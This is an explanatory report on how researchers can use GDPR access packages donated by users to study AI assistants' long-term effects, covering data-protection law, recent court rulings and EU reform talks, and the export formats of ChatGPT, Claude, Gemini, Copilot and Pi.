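# Using GDPR access packages to measure how AI assistants affect their users over time

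## What is an access package, and why use one to study AI assistants?

An access package is the set of files that an online service gives to a user who asks for the personal data it holds about them. When the service is an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the package includes the chat history, with the user's messages, the assistant's replies, and their times. Some users give all or part of their package to researchers, who call this data donation and call these users donors. A donated package can cover several years of ordinary conversations, and researchers can get it without the cooperation of the company that runs the assistant. But that company compiles the files, so it is unclear how independent they are as evidence about its product.

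### The law behind the package

Access packages exist because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives people a "right of access", which lets them ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them and, if it does, obtain a copy. The "controller" must answer the request. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller as the actor that determines the purposes and means of the processing. For an AI assistant, that is normally the company that runs it, or more plainly the "provider", such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, says the controller must answer within one month, with two more for complex requests.

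Large services meet most requests for personal data with a download button or a web form, so few users need to write a letter. Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*, listed such tools at Google, Facebook, Apple, Netflix and other companies, and knew of only one large global service, WeChat, that restricted them to Europe. As a result, a European law also gives researchers data from well outside Europe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, gathered the histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, all through ChatGPT's built-in export feature. However, a self-service export may return less than a formal request for all personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR should return.

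The package arrives as an archive of files. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a study that collected ChatGPT histories from 300 users, describes a file of profile details such as name and phone number, a file of conversations, a list of the conversations the user had shared with other people, the user's ratings of replies, and the PDFs and images exchanged between user and assistant. Researchers most want the conversation file, which contains the text from both sides, along with a time, an identifier and the name of the model in use for each message. The basic unit is the turn, which is one user message and its reply. The service stores turns in conversations, also called threads, and turns in the same conversation can be days apart.

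### One student's chat history

A small study at Utrecht University shows how a package gets from a provider to a researcher. Media scholars Karin van Es and Dennis Nguyen wanted to know how humanities students really used ChatGPT. Starting in October 2024, they and an assistant collected the ChatGPT histories of 15 students. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, has described the procedure.

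A student comes to a session on campus, hears a research assistant explain the project, and fills in a short survey. She then opens ChatGPT and requests her data. OpenAI emails her when it is ready, usually within minutes. The file she downloads is in JSON, which is easier for software to read than for people, so she opens it in Port, a web application that runs entirely inside her own browser. Port extracts only the conversations and puts them in a table that she can search. If she is content with what she sees, she clicks a button to send the table to the researchers, who receive nothing from the package before then. The session takes between half an hour and an hour, and she receives a gift card worth 15 euros.

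Chat histories are sensitive, and the Utrecht team worried in particular that a student's conversations might show that she had cheated. The university therefore signed a document promising never to make the researchers hand over the data for a fraud or plagiarism case. OpenAI's only role was to answer the access request. The provider does not need to agree to the study or even know that it is taking place.

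Donors don't have to give researchers the text of their conversations. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 52 American users load their ChatGPT or Claude histories into a tool that sent the messages to Google's Gemini model for labelling. The researchers kept only the labels, timestamps and usage statistics, which each donor could inspect before uploading.

### From social media to chatbots

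The students in Utrecht followed almost exactly the procedure that Boeschoten and colleagues proposed in 2020: recruit people, have them request their packages, extract the relevant parts on their own devices, ask for consent, and send the result. The proposal grew out of frustration with social media companies. Social scientists had for years used the data feeds that platforms opened to outside programmers, but then the platforms closed or restricted them. Boeschoten and colleagues argued that negotiated deals with the companies did not solve the problem, because a company could still withdraw and nobody outside could verify that the data were complete.

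Donation studies multiplied after that. Hase and colleagues reviewed twelve projects that ran between 2018 and 2024. The earliest looked for signs of depression in Facebook data, and later ones dealt with news, elections, health behaviour and Netflix viewing. None covered an AI assistant. In August 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American digital-rights group, urged AI companies to build ways for users to share their chat logs with researchers. The Utrecht study began two months later, and by 2026 researchers were collecting histories from hundreds of people at a time.

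Social scientists mostly call an access package a "data download package" (DDP). The other common name, "subject access request package" (SARP), comes from *How to Drill Into Silos*, a paper by the computer scientists Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas (2024). They use it for any electronic copy of personal data that a service returns to a user, whether the user relied on the right of access, the GDPR's related right to move data between services, or a similar law elsewhere.

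Their main purpose was to provide examples for people who want to build software that reads these packages. Real packages contain personal information, so they invented two users, gave each a dedicated iPhone, and opened accounts for both with Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and LinkedIn. They used one set of accounts for two months and the other for four, searching, liking posts, watching free videos with advertisements and chatting only with the other research accounts. Then they asked each service for all the data it held on the two users. The requests that succeeded took six days at most. LinkedIn sent a basic export within 20 minutes and a fuller one within two days. Apple's first package never arrived for one user and was incomplete for the other. The team removed identifying details and released the packages for anyone to use.

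The researchers had used both identities themselves, so they could compare the packages with what they remembered doing. Google's package contained no advertising data, although advertisements had run during their YouTube videos. LinkedIn's package recorded 98 clicked advertisements for a user who had tried not to click on any, but only 30 reactions, such as likes, which the same user had given regularly. The file identified each advertisement only by an ID, so the researchers could not tell which ones LinkedIn had counted. Leschke and colleagues call these findings rudimentary, and two lightly used identities are a weak basis for any general claim. None of the five services was an AI assistant, but the method carries over. Researchers can check a package against an audit account, which they operate themselves while logging every action.

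### Why outsiders want these records

Long records matter because some effects of a chatbot may only be visible over time. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may just be curious, but if they are spread over ten weekly sessions, they may point to something worse. Researchers who see only one session at a time cannot tell these cases apart. But Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, acknowledge that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-run conversation data.

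The companies publish reports on how people use their assistants, and these draw on far more users than any donation study will reach, but outsiders cannot re-analyse the data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that the reports sort conversations into fixed categories and release only summary statistics. For instance, OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. Researchers can separate them only if they have the conversations themselves.

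Researchers could instead ask users how they use AI, but the answers are less reliable than one might hope. Cheng and colleagues had their 52 donors rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, such as having it make a decision or lay out options, and compared the rankings with the donated histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Some of that gap may come from donors reading the categories differently from the software that applied them. Nearly all the donors later agreed that the analysis of their history was accurate, but this is weak evidence because they had just been shown a chart of their own behaviour. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports three experiments on simple tasks, with 2,691 participants in all, in which people on average underestimated how much they were using AI.

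Self-reports still have some value, however. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a data donation study of TikTok users, found that about 60% of participants had a logged viewing time within the range they had reported, give or take a quarter, and 74% were about right on how often they opened the app. People seem to have a rough idea of how much they use a service. A log adds most by showing what they do with an assistant, and in what proportions, which is harder to recall.

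### Use, exposure and outcomes

Suppose someone asks an assistant every few weeks whether to leave their partner. The dates and the topic are a pattern of use. The replies, which might urge the person to leave or ask what they want, are exposure, meaning what the assistant said and did to the user, as far as the log shows. Whether the person leaves, and whether they are better off for it, is an outcome, a change in the user's life or mind that the chat history may never mention.

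Patterns of use are the easiest of these to get from a package and the most common subject of published work. Exposure can also be studied, since the package contains the assistant's side of the conversation, but someone still has to decide what counts as, say, flattery or pressure. Outcomes usually need a separate measurement. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user may have a symptom without ever mentioning it, so its absence from the log is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues tracked how often people handed personal judgements to an assistant, but did not measure whether anyone's autonomy or well-being suffered.

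*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used the combined design, surveying users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, about their well-being and inviting them to donate their chats. Donors exported the chats with a browser extension rather than through an access package, but the same logic applies. Measuring well-being separately from the chats also helps avoid circular reasoning. If researchers infer loneliness from people's messages and then report that lonely people write certain kinds of messages, the finding partly results from how they measured loneliness. In *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) consider the key advantage of donation to be that the outcome need not come from the same log as the behaviour.

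Pairing a log with a survey does not by itself show that the assistant caused the outcome. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, and a divorce can change both a person's mood and how they use the assistant.

### Three tests

Donated packages support stronger claims if the sample is unbiased and the record is complete and independent of the provider.

Completeness is the share of the account's actual activity that appears in the package. Experience with social media suggests that packages are not close to complete, even though the law entitles users to all their data. In all twelve projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported that the platform gave no information on whether its packages were complete. As Zhao and colleagues point out, platforms build these archives to answer access requests, and the contents and level of detail can change from year to year. Researchers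 can check for gaps, though the work is tedious. The TikTok team screen-recorded themselves watching videos, requested their own data, and compared the two.

An unbiased sample is hard to get because donating data is demanding. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users, in which about 80% said they were willing to donate but only about a third of those did, or roughly a quarter of everyone asked. Low participation is a bigger problem when donors differ from non-donors, as they did in *The Rise of AI Companions*. The 237 people who donated chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who did not donate. Users with higher well-being were also less likely to donate, which is a serious problem when well-being is the outcome under study.

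Completeness and sampling both fit into the scheme that Boeschoten and colleagues drew up for donation studies, which divides errors into those of measurement and those of representation. Independence depends on who controls the evidence. An access package is more independent than a company report because the provider does not choose the donors, set the research question or approve the paper. But the provider still decides which events to store and which of them to export. An ordinary decision about what belongs in an export, made without any intent to mislead, could explain the missing YouTube advertisements. To test a package, researchers therefore need a second record that the provider did not make, such as a screen recording or the log of an audit account.

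## What does the law let users obtain, and can they ask for it in order to donate it?

Two GDPR rights matter to donors. The right of access, in Article 15, covers nearly everything a provider holds about a user. The right to data portability, in Article 20, covers less, but lawmakers designed it for people who want to take their data elsewhere. Article 12 sets the deadline for a provider to answer either kind of request and the grounds for refusing one.

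### What the right of access covers

Article 15(1) of the GDPR entitles users to access their personal data and to learn why the data are processed, who receives them, how long the provider plans to keep them, and the source of any data that did not come from the user. Article 15(3) adds a right to a copy of the data.

In May 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled a long uncertainty about how literally to take the word "copy". It ruled in case C-487/21 that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their personal data, including whole documents or database extracts if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. The case arose because someone in Austria had asked CRIF, a credit information agency, for the emails and database extracts that contained their data, and the agency had sent a summary instead. An AI company therefore cannot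 answer an access request with only a summary of the user's conversations.

Users' right to the full text of a chat depends on how much of it is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The user's own messages are easy to classify as personal data, because even a question about pasta, stored under someone's account with a timestamp, shows what that person asked and when.

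The assistant's replies are harder to classify, and two older CJEU cases support different answers. In *YS* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an official's memo about a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in the same memo were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, since they concerned the candidate's performance and could affect them. A reply that tells a user their symptoms sound like anxiety resembles the examiner's comments, while a standard recipe for carbonara is closer to the legal analysis. But under the CRIF ruling, people must also receive any context they need to understand their data, and a user message such as "yes, do the second one" makes no sense without the reply before it. The right of access therefore probably covers most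 replies. The question rarely matters in practice, because ChatGPT's export already includes the replies.

Some assistants also store memories, which are short notes about the user that carry over between conversations. A note that someone is vegetarian and has two children is personal data, whether the user dictated it or the software extracted it from a chat. In the CRIF case the Court also treated information that results from processing, such as a credit assessment, as personal data. The EDPB takes the same view in its *Guidelines 01/2022* on the right of access, finalised in 2023. An inferred age, or a flag marking a conversation as a possible sign of self-harm, would therefore fall under Article 15 if the provider stores it and can link it to the account. Such a flag would be valuable to researchers because it would show what the provider's systems had detected about the user.

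Technical logs count too when they concern an identifiable user. The EDPB's guidelines mention access logs, search activity and clicks. In June 2023, the CJEU ruled on logs of staff viewing a customer's data (case C-579/21). An employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also a customer, had learned that other staff had viewed the employee's customer data, and wanted to know who, when and why. The Court held that the bank had to disclose the dates and purposes. It did not have to name the staff, who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless the customer needed the names to exercise their rights effectively. Even then, the staff's own rights had to be taken into account. By the same reasoning, if a provider's safety team reads someone's chats, the user can ask when and why.

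Article 15(4) limits the right to a copy where it would harm the rights and freedoms of others. This could apply to a friend whose messages the user pasted into a chat, although returning text that the user supplied seems unlikely to do much harm. A provider is more likely to cite trade secrets, for example to withhold details of how a safety filter scores a message. According to the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU added that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

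Timing is a bigger limitation for research on long-term effects, because the right covers only what the provider holds when the request arrives. A provider does not have to keep old data in case someone asks for it, so a user who deleted their 2024 conversations may have no legal way to recover them in 2026.

### The narrower right to portability

Article 20 covers personal data that the user has "provided" to the company, if the company processes them by automated means and on the basis of the user's consent or a contract. The company must supply these data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. In guidelines issued in 2017, European regulators interpreted "provided" to include data that a company observes as someone uses its service, such as an activity history, but not what the company infers from those data.

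Applied to an AI assistant, the two rights compare roughly as follows. The entries marked "doubtful" are interpretations of the rules above, not rulings.

| Data | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and uploads | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant's replies | Yes if about the user; probably also where needed as context | Doubtful, since the service generated them |
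| Stored memories | Yes | Yes if the user dictated them; otherwise doubtful |
| Inferences, such as an estimated age | Yes | No |
| Logs of the user's activity | Yes | Yes |
| Logs of staff viewing the user's data | Dates and purposes, but usually not names | No |

Article 20 explicitly lets users transmit their data to another controller "without hindrance", and a university running a study is normally a controller. Users can also have the provider send the data directly to the university, where this is technically feasible. However, someone who relied on Article 20 alone might receive only their own side of the conversation. To donate the assistant's replies, or anything the provider has inferred, they need Article 15.

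### Deadlines and refusals

A provider that needs longer than the usual month to respond must tell the user and explain why before that month ends. If it refuses the request, it must explain why within the same month and tell the user that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

Most donors never reach this stage because they use the export button. In its guidelines, the EDPB accepts such tools as a way to answer access requests, but says they must not limit what the user receives. If the export leaves something out, the provider has to supply it in another way. A user whose export contains only conversations can still demand stored memories, inferences and logs through a formal access request, although providers may not comply.

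Under Article 12(5), a provider may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. The provider must prove that the request meets this standard. The EDPB does not accept the work involved in answering a request as a sufficient reason to refuse it.

The word "repetitive" could matter to researchers who want the same donors to request a package every month or two. Under the EDPB's guidelines, repeat requests are less likely to be excessive when the data change often, and someone's chat history may change daily. The EDPB also considers repeat requests unlikely to be excessive if the company can easily answer them electronically. In January 2025, in case C-416/23, the CJEU considered a person who had sent the Austrian regulator 77 complaints in about 20 months. It held that the number alone did not make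 them excessive, and that the regulator had to show an abusive intention. That case concerned complaints to regulators, not requests to companies, but the GDPR uses the same words for both. Monthly requests for research are probably not excessive, especially through an export button that takes the provider almost no effort.

### Do donors need a good reason?

Donors ask for their data because a researcher invited them to, and often because the researcher pays them. A provider might object that the right of access exists to let people check how companies use their data, not to provide social scientists with data.

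In October 2023 the CJEU rejected a similar objection in *FT v DW*, case C-307/22. A patient who suspected mistakes in their dental treatment had asked for a copy of their records to prepare a claim against the dentist, who wanted them to pay for it, as German law allowed. The Court held that the first copy had to be free even if the patient's reasons had nothing to do with data protection, and that people do not have to give reasons. By the same reasoning, a student should be able to request their data in order to donate it to a university.

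A more recent ruling has made this less certain. On 19 March 2026, the CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that a company can refuse even someone's first access request as excessive. An Austrian resident had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and sent it an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that the person habitually subscribed to newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. The person demanded at least 1,000 euros for the refusal.

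The Court set a two-part test, and the company must prove both parts. The person must have made the request for a purpose other than learning about the processing and checking that it is lawful. They must also have had an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for gaining an advantage from the GDPR. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the Court wanted a restrictive interpretation and a high threshold. But the blog's summary also gives the pursuit of other purposes as an example of what can make a request excessive, which could suggest that the first part is enough. The operative part of the judgment requires both, and this reading is also the easiest to reconcile with *FT v DW*.

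A student who has used ChatGPT for two years might request their package because a university offers a 15-euro gift card. The provider could argue that the student only wants the money. This might satisfy the first part of the test, although donors who look through their data before sending them do learn something about the processing. The second part is much harder to prove. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release about the ruling, lists the circumstances that count: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided them, how much time passed before the request, and how they behaved. The student typed those messages to get help with essays or recipes, long before hearing of the study, and has no history of suing companies. The student also gets the gift card only if the provider complies, unlike the newsletter subscriber, who stood to gain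 if the company refused.

Providers could more easily challenge some research requests as abusive. Someone might open an account just to qualify for a payment, chat for a week and then request the data. Audit accounts are even more open to challenge, since researchers create them to see what the provider returns. As with the newsletter, the requester supplies data mainly to request them back soon afterwards. The researchers are not seeking compensation, and the press release describes abusive intention only in those terms. But the judgment uses the broader term "an advantage", so a provider might still argue that the request is abusive. Researchers can mostly avoid the problem by using the export button for audit accounts and saving formal access requests for accounts with a real history.

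The Court also confirmed that people can claim compensation when a provider violates their right of access, for example by wrongly refusing a request. The damage can include losing control of their data or not knowing whether a company has processed it. They have to show that they actually suffered this damage and that their own conduct was not its main cause.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to the rule on refusing access requests. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. One amendment would have let companies treat an access request as abusive if the person made it for "purposes other than the protection of their data".

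This wording would have hurt data donation. Contributing to a study of chatbots is not a way of protecting one's data, so a provider could have refused a donor's request without showing that the donor acted in bad faith. The Commission also wanted to lower the burden of proof, so that companies would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Its explanatory text described overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive. That could have included donors' requests, because a researcher who wants a complete record needs the donor to ask for everything.

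The Commission had people like the newsletter subscriber in mind. Its examples of abuse included provoking a refusal to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. It justified the lower burden of proof by arguing that a company cannot easily prove what a requester intends, because most of the evidence is outside the company's control. That argument is fair for people who threaten small shops with lawsuits, but the wording would have covered many others, including the patient in *FT v DW*. The restriction would have applied only to access requests, so donors could still have used Article 20 to obtain their own messages.

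The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved away from this approach in the first half of 2026. The explanatory text of the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, no longer treats every purpose other than data protection as abuse. A request is excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples of abuse are a flood of near-identical requests meant only to harm the company, an offer to withdraw a request for a benefit, a request made solely to get compensation for a violation the person provoked, and attempts to disrupt court proceedings or burden public authorities. Repeated requests may indicate abuse but are not automatically excessive. The draft also drops the lower burden of proof and the sentence about overly broad requests. Under this text, an ordinary donor would be about as safe as under *Brillen Rottler*.

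Some governments wanted to make refusals easier by giving companies a rule that was simpler to apply. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June by the country then chairing the negotiations, describes their proposal to let companies refuse a request if objective circumstances gave them "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive or abusive. The chair objected that this would weaken people's rights, did not match the Court's latest case law, and would lead to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. The chair nevertheless included the wording in brackets and asked governments which version they preferred.

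The talks then stalled. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech trade association AAVIT, reports that an agreement planned for the end of June fell through after a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time. Ambassadors again failed to reach an agreement on 7 October, but agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's published objections concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not access requests.

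The mandate is meant to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's press release does not specify how much easier. For donors, a lot depends on the burden of proof. If a provider has to demonstrate an abusive intention, showing that someone took part in a study does little to help its case. If it only needs reasonable grounds, it could refuse by citing a recruitment page that offers money for access packages, and the donor would have to complain to a regulator. The donor might well win, since research is not abuse under either version, but a complaint can take months and few people would go through one for 15 euros.

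None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate a final text with the Council. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb considered 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group harmful to privacy. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government asked for a deal by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the mandate. The EU now looks set to miss that deadline.

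Critics object to both the package's content and how the Commission made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the Commission used a fast procedure meant for technical changes to lower data protection, without a full impact assessment. It thinks a court could annul the resulting laws for this reason. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the Council's decision to drop several of the Commission's larger changes, such as a new definition of personal data, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Business groups wanted to keep more of them. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' organisation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification and that the package has taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

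Some people do use access requests to manufacture claims against companies, but *Brillen Rottler* already allows companies to refuse those requests. It is less clear what a broader rule would add, beyond letting companies refuse requests that are merely inconvenient. Any new rule would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees people access to their own data, so the CJEU might interpret the rule narrowly.

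### Donors outside the EU

Whether the GDPR applies depends on where the user is and where the company is established, not on citizenship. An American student in Utrecht can use it to request data from an American provider that offers its assistant there. A Dutch citizen living in Chicago usually cannot, unless the provider handles their data in connection with an office in the EU. Since February 2024, OpenAI has named an Irish subsidiary as the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, while an American company is responsible for the data of users in the United States.

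Some countries have similar laws. The United Kingdom kept its version of the GDPR after Brexit, although a 2025 act limits the right of access to what a company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The United States has no general federal right of access, but California's privacy law lets residents obtain the specific pieces of personal information that a larger business has collected about them, normally within 45 days and up to twice a year. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences the business has drawn about them. Whether the American donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues had a legal right to their data may therefore have depended on where they lived.

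The differences are larger among the four countries where Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories. Brazil's data protection law gives companies 15 days to answer an access request in full, and users can request a complete electronic copy if the company relies on consent or a contract to process their data. Nigeria's 2023 act also gives users a right to an electronic copy, but lets companies charge for it if the cost to them would otherwise be unreasonable. India's 2023 act gives users a right only to a summary of their data, and under rules the government published in November 2025, this right would not take effect for another 18 months. Pakistan had drafted a general data protection law by 2025 but had not passed it.

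People in all four countries could nevertheless donate because OpenAI offers its export button worldwide. Many of them had no enforceable right to the export and relied on company policy. A provider could remove the replies from the Pakistani export, or stop offering the export there, without breaking any access law. It has some reason not to, since it must build the tool for Europe anyway and running two versions costs more than running one. But researchers who compare countries should have every donor use the same export, even where some could get more through a formal access request. Otherwise a difference between German and Indian users may only reflect what each group could obtain.

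## What does an AI assistant's access package contain?

According to OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, ChatGPT users can request their package with an export button in ChatGPT's settings or through the Privacy Portal, OpenAI's website for privacy requests. OpenAI describes the ZIP file in the same words for both routes and mentions no difference in contents. The package can take up to seven days to arrive. The download link from a settings export expires after 24 hours, and the user must sign in to the same account to open it. Requests through the Privacy Portal have their own expiry date, and people who can no longer sign in can also use the portal.

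The link expires quickly, which may be a bigger problem for a study than the wait. Students in the Utrecht study usually had their files within minutes, while a research assistant was still in the room. If a package takes four days, the donor is at home when the email arrives and has one day to notice it and download the file before having to start again.

Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces have no export button, so their users have to ask the workspace owner. In university workspaces, whether users can export their data depends on their role and the administrator's settings. Most donated packages therefore come from personal accounts and may leave out much of what the donor does with ChatGPT at work.

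### The files in a ChatGPT package

OpenAI describes the package only in general terms. The fullest lists of its files come from developers who write software to read them. The table combines OpenAI's help pages with two of these lists. *ChatGPT Export Format* is the documentation for a program that converts exports into readable text. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* comes from a project that translates the exports of different assistants into a common format.

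| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| conversations.json, or several numbered files | All stored conversations, with the messages from both sides |
| shared_conversations.json | ID, title and anonymity setting of each conversation the user shared by link |
| message_feedback.json | The user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| user.json | Email address, phone number, birth year and subscription |
| user_settings.json | Preferences, such as the chosen voice and whether OpenAI may train on the chats |
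| export_manifest.json | The name and size of every file in the package |
| Uploaded and generated files | Documents, images and code from the conversations |
| index.html | A viewer for searching the conversations in a browser |

The example rating in *ChatGPT Export Format* has a time and a conversation ID but no message ID, so in a long conversation a researcher may not be able to tell which reply the user rated. A researcher can use the manifest to check whether a donor's upload lost a file, but not whether OpenAI left something out, because OpenAI also writes the manifest.

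The conversation file is much more detailed. Each conversation has an ID, a title, and the times when it began and last changed. Each message has its text, an ID, a time, a content type (plain text, or text mixed with images), the role of its sender, and often the model name. The sender can be the user, the assistant, or a tool, which is a program that the assistant calls to do something such as run code or search files.

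Model names let researchers check whether a change in the replies coincided with a change of model. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the 1,252 histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, which run from December 2022 to February 2026 and so span models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family. But the names are easily lost if donors don't hand over the original files. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. At least eight of the logs were PDF or Word files, and the team's summary gives the main model for the JSON and HTML logs but not for these.

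The format also changes over time. In *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Marty reports that several numbered files replaced the single conversation file in mid-February, apparently of 2026. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* mentions numbered files only for larger exports, so researchers should expect both formats. A script that looks for the old file name will find nothing in a package with numbered files. Reading only the first numbered file is worse, because the script will miss most of a heavy user's history without showing an error. The viewer is also new and replaces chat.html, a page that simply displayed the conversations. The Australian Internet Observatory, which builds tools for reading access packages, points out in its *DDP FAQ* that platforms don't share a standard format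 either.

### Packages from other assistants

The next table compares what five providers describe on their help pages. Pi is a companion app, which people use mainly for conversation and emotional support.

| Assistant | How to request | What the user gets | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings or Privacy Portal | Conversations, files and account data | Up to 7 days; settings link lasts 24 hours |
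| Claude | Settings, on the web or desktop app only | Conversations, account data and voice recordings, but not the original uploaded files | "Small delay"; link lasts 24 hours and may work only once |
| Gemini | Google Takeout, Google's general export tool | Chats, uploads and generated media | A few hours to a few days; link lasts 7 days |
| Copilot | Microsoft's privacy dashboard | Prompts and replies as a spreadsheet file | Direct download |
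| Pi | Account settings | The whole chat history in one JSON file | Depends on the length of the history |

Donors can easily pick the wrong option in some of these exports. In Google Takeout, the box labelled "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customised versions of the assistant. To get their chats, users have to tick "My Activity" and then select Gemini Apps within it, according to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. Copilot users may need several downloads, since Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes separate exports for the Copilot apps, for Copilot inside programs such as Word, and for Copilot Chat. In *Claude Data File Retro*, the research panel company Measure Protocol tells its donors to select "All" when they export from Claude, which suggests that the menu also offers a narrower choice.

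Claude's package supports much of the same research as ChatGPT's, except research on conversations about uploaded files. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* states that the export leaves out the original files, so a researcher might read Claude's advice about a rental contract without being able to see the contract.

The structure of Gemini's export is less clear, because two sources describe it differently. *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (Krausality, 2025), based on a test in July 2025, reports a flat list of single questions and answers with no conversation IDs or titles. The blogger could only guess which ones belonged together from how close they were in time. The University of Michigan's *Google: Export Gemini Chat History* describes the download as a web page containing chat threads. Google may have changed the format since the test, or the two sources may have looked at different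 versions of the file, so anyone planning a study should export an account of their own first. Google also lets users schedule exports to repeat automatically at an interval they choose, which would suit long-term research particularly well.

Copilot's main file has four columns, for conversation, time, author and message, according to Portable AI Memory's *Microsoft / Copilot*. It has no column for the model, so researchers can link a change in the replies to a new model only if they know from another source when Microsoft introduced it. A study that compares Copilot with ChatGPT can use only the data that both packages contain.

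Pi's export is the simplest. Pi's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?* explains that users can download their full history but not individual chats, so a donor who wants to keep one conversation private must delete it from the file afterwards. Replika's *GDPR Compliance Right to Erasure* provides a template for asking the company to erase all personal data, but none for requesting a copy. European users can still send Replika a formal access request, but they have to write it themselves.

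### Why a conversation is a tree

The file stores a ChatGPT conversation as a tree of messages, because users can edit a prompt they have already sent or ask for another reply to the same prompt. Either action starts a new branch, and the old one stays in the file. Each message has a "parent" field with the ID of the message it follows. The "current_node" field identifies the last message of the current branch, and software can rebuild that branch by following the parent IDs back to the start.

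Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job. The first reply recommends waiting, so the user asks for another, and this one is in favour of quitting. The user continues from there and asks for a resignation letter. The letter sounds too harsh, so they edit the request to ask for a friendlier one and get a second letter. The file then contains these messages:

| Message | Parent | In the final thread? |
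|---|---|---|
| A: prompt 1, about quitting | None | Yes |
| B: first reply, recommends waiting | A | No |
| C: second reply, in favour of quitting | A | Yes |
| D: prompt 2, requests a letter | C | No |
| E: reply with a harsh letter | D | No |
| F: edited prompt 2, requests a friendlier letter | C | Yes |
| G: reply with a friendlier letter | F | Yes |

There are seven messages and four prompt-reply pairs: A with B, A with C, D with E, and F with G. The final thread has only two turns, A with C and F with G. A real file also has an empty starting node above A, and sometimes system or tool messages in between. From the same file, a researcher who counts every pair would report twice as many turns for this user as one who counts only the final thread.

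The right count depends on the research question. Someone studying how conversations develop will usually want only the final thread. Moore and colleagues kept one such branch per conversation and dropped hidden messages. Someone studying exposure should keep all the branches, because the user probably read the advice to wait before asking for a second opinion. The discarded branch may be the most interesting part of this conversation, since it shows the user asking again until the assistant gave a different answer. A researcher who looked only at the final thread would conclude that ChatGPT had simply encouraged the user to quit.

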